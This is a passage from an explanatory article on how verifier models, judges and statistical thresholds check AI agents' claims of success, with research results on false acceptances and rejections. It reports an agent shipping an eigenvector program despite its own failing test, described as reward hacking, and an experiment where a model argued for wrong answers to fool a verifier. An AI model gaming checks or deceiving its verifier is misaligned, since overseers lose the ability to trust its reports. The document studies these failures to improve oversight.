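| It read one clause of the task too literally | It rejected the only attempt that had passed | A clause named three libraries for a video program, and the attempt also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python |
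| It could not run the decisive check | It neither verified nor refuted any attempt | The cell outlines described earlier |

Sun and colleagues reran some of the tasks with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of GPT-5.6 Luna. Terra also misread the clause about the libraries, but it did better on a task that asked for the document fifth most similar to a query. Luna had treated the agent's own ranking as evidence and so accepted an attempt with the wrong document, while Terra gave that attempt only an intermediate grade.

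This is less of an improvement than it sounds, because Terra's conditions covered what the agent had recorded and what the file contained, but not whether the ranking was right. All the conditions Terra could check held, and it withheld full approval only because one piece of the record was unavailable.

### A counterexample that the benchmark missed

The eigenvector task from the first section shows how a refutation can expose a fault that a test suite missed. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a vector *v* that *A* stretches without turning, so *Av* = *λv*, where the number *λ* is the eigenvalue. The agent's program had to find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than the NumPy library, and *Av* and *λv* had to agree under NumPy's standard closeness test.

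For matrices with two rows, (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the agent had written a shortcut. Whenever *b* was not zero, it used the vector (*b*, *λ* − *a*). This is correct algebra, but computers store numbers with only about 16 digits. The verifier found a matrix in which *a* and *b* are both about −5.4 × 10²³, *c* is −0.53 and *d* is 0.93. Here *λ* differs from *a* by only about a half, while neighbouring stored numbers of this size are about 67 million apart. The program therefore computed *λ* − *a* as exactly zero and returned the vector (−1, 0). The two sides of the condition then come out as

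*Av* = (5.4 × 10²³, 0.53) and *λv* = (5.4 × 10²³, 0).

The second entries differ, so the program fails the stated condition. NumPy passes on the same matrix, and so does (*λ* − *d*, *c*), another formula for the same eigenvector.

The benchmark's two correctness tests shared a random seed, so they covered only one matrix of each size. A speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers. The agent's own tests found no failures on 500 ordinary matrices of each size, but a later test with entries of very different magnitudes failed on a matrix with two rows. The agent still delivered the program with the shortcut.

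Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the task. The agent's own failed test is some evidence for that. But the error is only about one part in 10²⁴ relative to the size of the matrix, and many users would accept the vector. The refutation is still right, because the task set an exact condition that a correct program can meet. If the user had asked only for an accurate eigenvector, rejecting the program on this evidence would have been much harder to justify.

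### Dialogue with the agent

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) return to questioning the model that made the claim, using a method they call prover-verifier deliberation. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims that a verifier model can check separately. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest of these claims. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. The researchers trust an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

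A companion paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), reports how often this happened for right and wrong first answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. In the table, *a* is the share of wrong first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged, and *b* is the share of right first answers that it did not accept unchanged.

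| Prover and verifier | Questions | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 75% |

The two papers give different figures for the Claude pair on GPQA Diamond, so that row is less certain than the others. Still, the false rejection rates are high in every row. GPT-5.4-mini accepted very few wrong answers, but it did not accept almost half of the right ones.

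On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not judge. A more capable verifier separated right from wrong answers on the same questions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Dialogue was also no more accurate than asking the same question several times. When Haiku had to raise at least one challenge, it accepted 65% of Sonnet's answers on GPQA Diamond, and 90% of those were right. When Sonnet answered each question eight separate times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. But the two methods made different mistakes. Answers passed both checks on 54% of the questions, and 96% of those answers were right.

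An agent might also defend a claim it knows to be false. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these arguments, and 9% when Sonnet knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, probably because honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions. The experiment covers only two simple strategies, and Sedoc and colleagues warn that their method assumes an honest prover.

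In all these tests, the verifier had only its own knowledge and the prover's arguments. When an agent has changed files, the verifier can use the agent's answer to find the right file and read it.

### How many passed checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when a reviewer has asked enough. They wrote it for a person questioning a language model, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier that meets its conditions. The rule depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer performs correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the reviewer performs it correctly. If mistaken checks always pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

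*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*r*. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. The reviewer rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out first. The limit *δ* holds however the model adapts its answers, if *q* and *c* are correct.

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices. A reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones, which is much less work than repeating the multiplication. If the product is wrong, this check exposes it at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, each check the product passes doubles the evidence, and five bring it to 32, more than the 20 needed for *δ* = 5%.

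A conference schedule is much harder to check this way. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. A schedule that violates one requirement passes 99% of such checks. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly, *r* is 0.991 and the rule requires more than 300 passes. Checking every requirement twice would be less work. So the rule is most useful when a single check has a good chance of revealing any fault.

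Every extra check gives the verifier another chance to reject a true claim. If each check independently has a 99% chance of passing a true claim, a rule that requires every check to pass will accept the claim with 95% probability after five checks, but only 5% after 300.

The reviewer may ask follow-up questions, but the model being reviewed could use its answers to steer those questions away from a fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the reviewer make a random check with a fixed probability in every round.

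A true claim never fails if the model answers adequately, the reviewer performs the check correctly, and the requirements being checked match what the claim means. The last assumption is safe for the schedule, because "no conflicts" means exactly that the schedule meets every requirement on the list. It is also safe for the matrix product, but not when a model has had to guess the requirements from an ordinary request.

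A more careful check would still have rejected the video program. The verifier correctly found that the program imported `sys`, but the program had passed the benchmark's tests, so the fault lay in the requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a formal version of a claim may not match what someone originally meant.

Repeating the checks makes this worse. Suppose correct work is checked against ten requirements, one of which is mistaken and rules the work out. With random checks, no mistakes by the reviewer and *δ* = 5%, the rule requires 29 passes. The correct work has only about a 5% chance of passing all 29, the same as faulty work that breaks one real requirement. A verifier that applies the rule to ordinary requests should therefore examine the failed requirement itself before rejecting the work.

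### What separation from the agent adds

A separate verifier can start with a fresh context, receive less information than the agent, or run on a different model. Designers often combine these approaches, but experiments suggest that some help more than others.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one that contained only the finished work. The F1 score for finding the errors was 28.6% in the new conversation and 27.1% in the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

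A reviewer from another developer found partly different errors. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two such reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and the records of Claude's reviews do not include the original model output.

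Hiding the answer from the verifier may not help either if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the others' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. When the models solved the same questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

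A test that the answer could fail helped more. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible difference between the two. If one answer says that a shadow is in the left lung and the other says the right, the question is which side the shadow is on. The model then answers this question in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and its observation determines the verdict. An early version overturned 24% of false acceptances but also 12% of correct acceptances. The finished method lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the answer.

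In a larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of problem. They measured how much more often the answers a verifier accepted were right than answers in general. This gain was largest when the verifier came from another model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers.

Part of this difference may arise because strong models have little room to improve. A model that already solves 90% of problems can gain at most ten percentage points from checking itself, even if it judges fairly. The false acceptance rates are better evidence. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

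Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judge models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

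Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds more overlap in errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. So choosing a model from a different family is still sensible, but it may help less as models improve.

A verifier that shares an agent's blind spots can partly compensate by collecting evidence that does not depend on the model's judgment. When Sun and colleagues attached Agent-as-a-Verifier to a working agent, the agent solved more tasks even though both ran on the same model. A program that returns the wrong result for a particular matrix does so regardless of which model chose the matrix. But if the agent and verifier misread the request in the same way, the error can still go undetected, because the misreading determines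 what the verifier tests.

### Completion checks in coding tools

Commercial coding agents now include simpler checks at the point where the agent would stop. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the `/goal` command in Claude Code. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Each time Claude finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Haiku. This model returns a short reason and a verdict of "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues with the reason as guidance, and either of the other verdicts ends the goal.

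The evaluator runs separately from the model doing the work and sees only the conversation. It cannot call tools or read files. It resembles the transcript judges that often accepted false claims, but its task is easier because the user has stated an explicit condition. If Claude runs the tests and then edits the code, the evaluator can read the test output but has to detect that it is out of date.

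Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state, say how Claude should prove it, and list anything that must not change. The user therefore does much of the work that Agent-as-a-Verifier assigns to its compiler. The agent cannot narrow a condition set by the user, but the user can set one that is narrower than the actual goal, for example by asking only for passing tests.

For stronger evidence, the user can set up a Stop hook, a check that also runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. The hook can be a script that runs the tests itself, so the result does not depend on how a model reads the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can also start a subagent.

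OpenAI similarly advises users setting goals in Codex, its coding agent, to name one objective and one stopping condition, and to define the commands or files that prove progress. In the invoice example, a good stopping condition would be that the existing tests pass, a new test with invoices from December and January passes, and no existing test file has changed.

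## Where to set the rejection threshold, and when to leave a claim undecided

Even a careful check usually leaves some doubt. Suppose a verifier investigates the refund from the first section and estimates an 85% chance that the money went through. Whether it should accept the agent's claim depends on how harmful it would be to accept a false claim compared with rejecting a true one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

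Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection, and *s* the probability, given all the evidence, that the agent succeeded. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − *s*, so it costs (1 − *s*)*A* on average. Rejecting it costs *sR* on average. Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *s*)*A* is no more than *sR*, which means

*s* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection (*A* = 9 and *R* = 1), the threshold is 0.9. The verifier should then reject the refund claim, even though it is probably true. Only the ratio of *A* to *R* matters, so *A* = 90 and *R* = 10 give the same threshold. *R* depends mainly on what happens to rejected work, for example whether the agent has to do it again.

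The probability *s* depends on the base rate as well as on the evidence. When 60% of claims were true, 92% of the claims accepted by the example verifier in the first section were correct, which is above the threshold of 0.9. When only 15% of claims were true, 59% of the accepted claims were correct, so the verifier's approval would no longer be enough to justify accepting a claim.

The rule can also say how strong the evidence has to be. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a base rate of *p*, the verifier should accept when

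likelihood ratio ≥ (*A* / *R*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *A* = 9 and *R* = 1, accepting a claim requires a likelihood ratio of at least 6 for an agent whose claims are true 60% of the time, and at least 51 for one whose claims are true 15% of the time. The example verifier accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which is enough for the first agent but far too low for the second.

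### Asking a person

A verifier can also leave the claim undecided and refer it to a person. Suppose a review costs *h* and always gives the right answer. Accepting is cheaper than review if (1 − *s*)*A* is less than *h*, and rejecting is cheaper than review if *sR* is less than *h*. So the verifier should accept when *s* is above 1 − *h*/*A*, reject when *s* is below *h*/*R*, and refer everything in between. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the same choice for machines that read printed characters.

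With *A* = 9, *R* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.944 and 0.5. The table shows the average loss from each choice.

| Chance of success | Accept | Reject | Ask a person | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 70% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask a person |
| 85% | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Ask a person |
| 97% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Accept |

Review is never worth its cost if *h* is at least *AR* / (*A* + *R*), which is 0.9 in this example. That is the highest average cost of deciding without a person, and it occurs at the threshold from the previous section, where accepting and rejecting cost the same. A company that can review only a few claims should therefore start with those near the 0.9 threshold, where a review saves the most, and not with those near 0.5.

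Human reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range in which asking them makes sense. If a reviewer passes one failed run in ten but never rejects a successful one, the cut-offs become 0.94 and 0.74. Missed failures are a realistic concern, because when Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure.

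### Scores that are not probabilities

These rules work only if the verifier's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the runs it scores at 0.9 succeeded. Many scores are not calibrated. In the selection test from the last section, 77% of the scores from the judge LLM-as-a-Verifier lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and Sun and colleagues report that all of them lay between 0.346 and 0.625. A threshold of 0.9 would have rejected all 180 attempts, although at least 36 had passed the benchmark's tests.

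This is partly a result of how the judge builds its scores. As Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, explain, a model reads two attempts at a task and rates each from 1 to 20. The method rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, subtracts one from the other, and converts the difference *D* into a preference for the first attempt:

preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*)).

Since *D* is always between −1 and 1, the preference is always between 0.27 and 0.73, even if one attempt is perfect and the other worthless. An attempt's final score is the average of its preferences over several such comparisons. The 180 scores are probably such averages, in which case the formula alone would keep them fairly close to 0.5.

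A score like this compares an attempt with the other attempts. Five equally good attempts would each score about 0.5, as would five equally bad ones. The score is therefore suitable for picking the best attempt, which is what Kwok and colleagues designed the method for, but it can't be read as the probability that the agent succeeded.

The method also removes ties, even though ties can be useful as abstentions. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query 100 times. A judge that gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt 12 times, never preferred the incorrect one, and tied 88 times. With a 20-point scale and an average weighted by the probability the model gave each rating, the method preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. If every comparison must produce a choice and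 ties would be broken at random, the 20-point method is better, because the whole-number judge would be right only about 56 times. If a person can examine the ties and a wrong choice would do serious harm, the whole-number judge may be better.

An uncalibrated score can often be corrected using labelled runs. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the success rate of labelled runs that had similar scores, without reversing the order of any two scores. This can change what a score of 0.9 means, but it cannot help the verifier tell good runs from bad ones. Verifiers that are about equally good at telling runs apart can still differ widely in calibration. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same AUROC for a verifier of medical questions (0.70) and a verifier of mathematics problems (0.69), but the average gap between the score and the actual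 success rate was 0.02 for the medical verifier and 0.18 for the mathematical one.

### Stricter is not the same as better

A change to a verifier can make it stricter, better at telling success from failure, or both, and the false acceptance rate alone cannot show which. Rosset and colleagues switched WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2, the model their Universal Verifier uses. On an internal set of 140 web runs, the judge's false acceptance rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false rejection rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

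A measure from signal detection theory, *d*′ ("d-prime"), helps to separate the two effects. It treats the judge as giving each run a hidden score and accepting every run above some threshold. It also assumes that the scores of successful and failed runs form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(1 − *b*) − *z*(*a*),

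where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A judge that guesses has a *d*′ of 0. Under these assumptions, moving the threshold changes *a* and *b* but leaves *d*′ alone. The last column of the table follows from the published error rates.

| Judge | Model | *a* | *b* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
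| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.8 |

The new model made WebVoyager's judge much stricter and somewhat better at telling successes from failures. It made WebJudge stricter but hardly better, and its agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.33. The Universal Verifier is clearly better than both, which supports Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that its design matters more than its model. Its *d*′ is uncertain because only about 59 of the 140 runs had failed, and 1% of those is less than one run. With *a* = 0.03, *d*′ would be about 2.3.

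Rosset and colleagues describe their verifier's false positive rate as "near zero", but it also rejected 32% of the successful runs, or about 26 out of 81. On a second set of 106 runs, its false positive rate was 8% and its false rejection rate was 31%.

Part of this strictness may come from what the developers optimized. When Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent improve the verifier's prompts, they told it to raise kappa without raising the false acceptance rate, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. They set no similar limit on false rejections. The choice of model matters too. When they ran the Universal Verifier on several models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest false acceptance rate, but GPT-5 best balanced the two errors.

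Which judge is best depends on the costs of false rejections and false acceptances. The published figures imply that about 58% of the 140 runs succeeded, so the average cost per run is 0.58*bR* + 0.42*aA*. The next table compares the judges with two trivial policies.

| Judge or policy | *A* = 9, *R* = 1 | *A* = 1, *R* = 1 | *A* = 1, *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 1.84 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
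| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Accept every run | 3.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Reject every run | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.74 |

When a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the Universal Verifier is the only judge that does better than rejecting every run. If a false rejection is instead three times as bad as a false acceptance, accepting every run does better than using any of the judges, and WebVoyager's judge does better with the older model.

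The base rate also matters. Only about 17% of the runs in the second set succeeded, so a run that the Universal Verifier accepted had about a 64% chance of being a real success, compared with 99% in the first set. With *A* = 9, *R* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, a person should check the accepted runs in the second set.

### Thresholds written as rules about evidence

Many verifiers don't compute a probability, so their threshold is a rule about how much evidence a verdict requires. VeriCUA, for example, accepts a requirement after one persistent confirmation and rejects it after two refutations. Sun and colleagues note that requiring more refutations makes its verdicts more precise but leaves more runs undecided.

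A second refutation helps most when the two checks fail for different reasons. If each check wrongly refutes a met requirement 5% of the time, two independent checks will both wrongly refute it only 0.25% of the time. Two checks based on the same misreading of the request can easily fail together, so the second adds little.

The number of hard requirements also affects how strict the verifier is, because VeriCUA accepts a run only if it meets all of them. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA accepted a smaller share of successful runs as the number of hard requirements rose. Splitting a request into finer requirements can therefore make a verifier stricter unintentionally.

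Sauron has no "undecided" verdict and treats unresolved requirements as unmet, so missing evidence always counts against the agent. This need not produce many false rejections if the verifier is good at finding evidence. Sanayei and colleagues tested it on 637 pairs of matching runs, one with a planted fault and one without. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Autorubric, a judge that saw only the agent's final response, flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. When given the full trace, it flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones. The extra evidence reduced both Autorubric's missed faults and its false rejections, which changing the threshold could not have done.

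Agent-as-a-Verifier requires more evidence than Sauron does to reject a claim, because only a decisive check can refute one. Sun and colleagues define its five grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds on decisive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered files |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is weaker and depends on stated assumptions |
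| Partial | Every check that ran succeeded, but at least one necessary check could not run |
| Unverified | A check did not finish, an objection remains, or all the evidence comes from the record of the run |
| Refuted | Decisive evidence contradicts a mandatory condition |

The grades let each user choose a threshold. A bank might accept only "verified" payments and have staff check those with the three middle grades, while someone tidying a folder of holiday photos might accept anything the verifier has not refuted. To apply the cost rule, the designer would first have to measure how often claims with each grade are true.

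The system's logs also contain a score for each verdict. This score encodes the grade and the share of the task's conditions that the verifier confirmed, so it is not a probability. In the document-ranking task from the last section, the weaker model wrongly verified an attempt with a logged score of 0.9998.

### Voting and unanimity

When several verifiers check the same claim, the voting rule becomes another threshold. Suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of false claims and reject 20% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent.

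| Rule for accepting | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| At least one of three approves | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring a majority reduces both errors in this example. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false acceptances but rejects nearly half of the true claims. In practice, the gains are usually smaller because models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier experiments with repeated answers and similar models showed.

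Requiring unanimity also makes a system vulnerable to technical faults. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof in an unsolved problem about error-correcting codes. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none won unanimous approval. But on ten of them, the Claude verifier had returned an error or an answer the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a vote against the proof. The system could not have approved those ten attempts even if they had been correct, and nothing in its output alerted the researchers to the problem.

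Gemini approved three claimed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. Requiring at least two approvals would have prevented this, since no other verifier approved any attempt. No expert examined the three attempts, so they may not all have been wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a technical failure as an abstention and alerting the operator. The system could then rerun the missing review.

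Treating abstentions as votes against the agent caused a similar problem in a test of VeriCUA. Sun and colleagues ran the verifier several times on a set of phone tasks that included many difficult cases. Their rule for combining the results ignored abstentions and left a run undecided only if the remaining verdicts conflicted or there were none. This rule wrongly rejected 2 runs. Majority voting that counted each abstention as a vote for failure wrongly rejected 20 or 21, depending on the version, and did not reduce false acceptances.

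A designer can also require two verifiers to agree before rejecting a claim, but not before accepting one. On the 1,019 recorded runs in OSReward, a single model call labeled 625 as failures, about 84% of them correctly. VeriCUA's longer search independently labeled 179 of those 625 as failures, 93% of them correctly. Requiring both to agree cut wrong rejections from 101 to 13, but it also cut correct rejections from 524 to 166.

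### What VeriCUA left undecided

Sun and colleagues report how many runs VeriCUA decided when it had access to the machine and how often its verdicts matched the benchmarks' verdicts.

| Tasks | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs | Accuracy if abstentions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

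A verifier can reach high accuracy on decided runs by abstaining on the hard cases. But VeriCUA still did better than both baselines when every abstention counted as a failure verdict. The better baseline, the model-written script, was right on 82.4%, 75.9% and 76.9% of runs in the three settings. The OSWorld figure in the table may be too low, because the benchmark's script wrongly failed roughly 18 runs. Counting those runs as successes raises VeriCUA's accuracy on decided runs there to about 95%.

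Counting abstentions as failures greatly lowers recall, the share of successful runs that the verifier accepts. Counted this way, VeriCUA's recall was 87.9% on AndroidWorld, 71.3% on OSWorld and 60.0% on ScienceBoard. But the published rates imply that VeriCUA left most of the successful runs it didn't accept undecided, rather than rejecting them.

| Tasks | Successful runs | Accepted | Undecided | Rejected | Recall on decided runs |
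|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 33 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| OSWorld | 160 | 114 | about 42 | about 4 | 97% |
| ScienceBoard | 40 | 24 | about 13 | about 3 | 89% |

Chow's rule can be used to decide whether to treat an undecided run as a failure. By the benchmarks' labels, about 31% of the undecided runs on AndroidWorld had succeeded, 53% on OSWorld and 25% on ScienceBoard. With *A* = 9, *R* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the rule would favor rejecting the undecided runs on AndroidWorld and ScienceBoard and, by a very small margin, reviewing those on OSWorld. If *R*, the penalty for a false rejection, were 3 instead of 1, the rule would favor review on all three. Sun and colleagues count abstentions as failures because this suits the selection of training data, where a wrongly accepted run could teach the agent a mistake.

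A verifier with better evidence can leave fewer claims undecided without loosening its rules. In the earlier comparison on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 82% of runs when it had access to files and databases, up from 45% without it, and its verdicts were also right more often.

### Setting a limit on false rejections

The costs *A* and *R* can be hard to estimate, so a designer may find it easier to set a limit, such as rejecting no more than 10% of successful runs. E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues, converts the scores of any verifier into a rule that keeps to such a limit. It works while the agent is still running, so it can also stop a run that is likely to fail.

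Calibration alone cannot guarantee such a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, shown here with 100,000 runs. A perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99,000 of them a score of 0.005 and the other 1,000 a score of 0.5, so 495 runs in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. Rejecting every run that scores below 0.01 would reject 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. That may well minimize expected losses, since almost all of the rejected runs failed, but it does not keep false rejections to 1% of successful runs.

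Each additional check is another chance to reject good work, so a method that monitors a run from start to finish has to limit the chance of even one false rejection across all its checks.

E-valuator needs a set of earlier runs with the verifier's score after each step and a label for whether the run succeeded. It uses half of them to learn how scores relate to success. For each step, a simple statistical model estimates the chance of success from all the scores so far. E-valuator then calculates

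*M* = (chance of failure / chance of success) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the base rate. *M* estimates how many times more probable these scores are in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. It is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio used earlier.

E-valuator sets the threshold using the other half of the labelled runs. It takes only the successful ones, records the highest value that *M* reached in each, and picks a threshold that few successful runs should ever exceed. Using each run's peak accounts for the repeated checks, however many steps the run has.

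Suppose a designer wants to flag at most 10% of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues split this allowance into two parts. The threshold should flag at most 9% of successful runs, and there should be at most a 1% chance that an unlucky set of labelled runs makes the threshold too low. If the second half contains 100 successful runs, the calculation selects the third-highest peak. Suppose this peak is 20 and 60% of all runs succeed.

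After three steps, a new run's estimated chance of success is 20%. So *M* = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6, and the run continues. After the fourth step the chance falls to 5%, *M* rises to 28.5, and E-valuator flags the run. With this threshold, it flags a run only when the chance of success is below about 7%. The cost rule with *A* = 9 and *R* = 1 would not accept any run below 90%. The thresholds differ because E-valuator limits how often successful runs are flagged, while the cost rule in this example puts more weight on avoiding false acceptances.

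E-valuator needs enough successful runs to set a threshold. If α is the share of successful runs that may exceed the threshold and δ is the chance of an unlucky set, the second half must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. That is 49 for the example above, and 116 if the designer wants to flag at most 5% of successful runs. With fewer, E-valuator never flags any run, which keeps to the limit but is useless. Even above the minimum, a small set makes it cautious. In the example, only two of the 100 successful runs exceed the threshold, although the designer would have accepted up to nine.

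If the exact value of *M* were known, E-valuator could skip the second half and flag a run when *M* reached 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that at most a share α of successful runs would ever reach that value. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule to decide when a reviewer has asked enough, but theirs limits false acceptances. In practice, E-valuator has to estimate *M*, so the guarantee can fail. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a version of this shortcut, it flagged more than a share α of successful runs on several datasets.

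E-valuator's guarantee also holds only if the new runs resemble the labelled ones and the labels are right. If a company changes the agent, the verifier or the kind of task, it needs a new set of labelled runs. The limit applies to successful runs as a whole, so a verifier could reject 2% of those on easy tasks and 40% of those on hard ones and still average less than 10%.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, using three agents. E-valuator kept false rejections within the chosen limit on all six. The table shows the results at a 40% limit for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

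| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, flagged below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Ville's inequality with estimated *M* | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score with a threshold from labelled runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The third method also stayed within the limit, but it caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. E-valuator caught more because *M* uses the whole series of scores, while the third method uses only the lowest. The verifiers were weak, with AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70 across the six datasets. A better verifier would catch more failures at the same limit.

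E-valuator limits false rejections but not false acceptances. On HotpotQA, it missed 22% of the failed runs even when allowed to reject up to 40% of the successful ones, and a lower limit would let more failures through. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the roles of success and failure makes the method limit false acceptances instead, but then it gives no guarantee about false rejections.

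Stopping runs early also loses some correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator cut token use by 16%, but the share of problems the agent solved fell from 57% to 49%. That may be worthwhile if tokens are expensive and a person can easily restart a run. If each problem matters, it is probably better to let the agent finish.

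## What a false rejection costs

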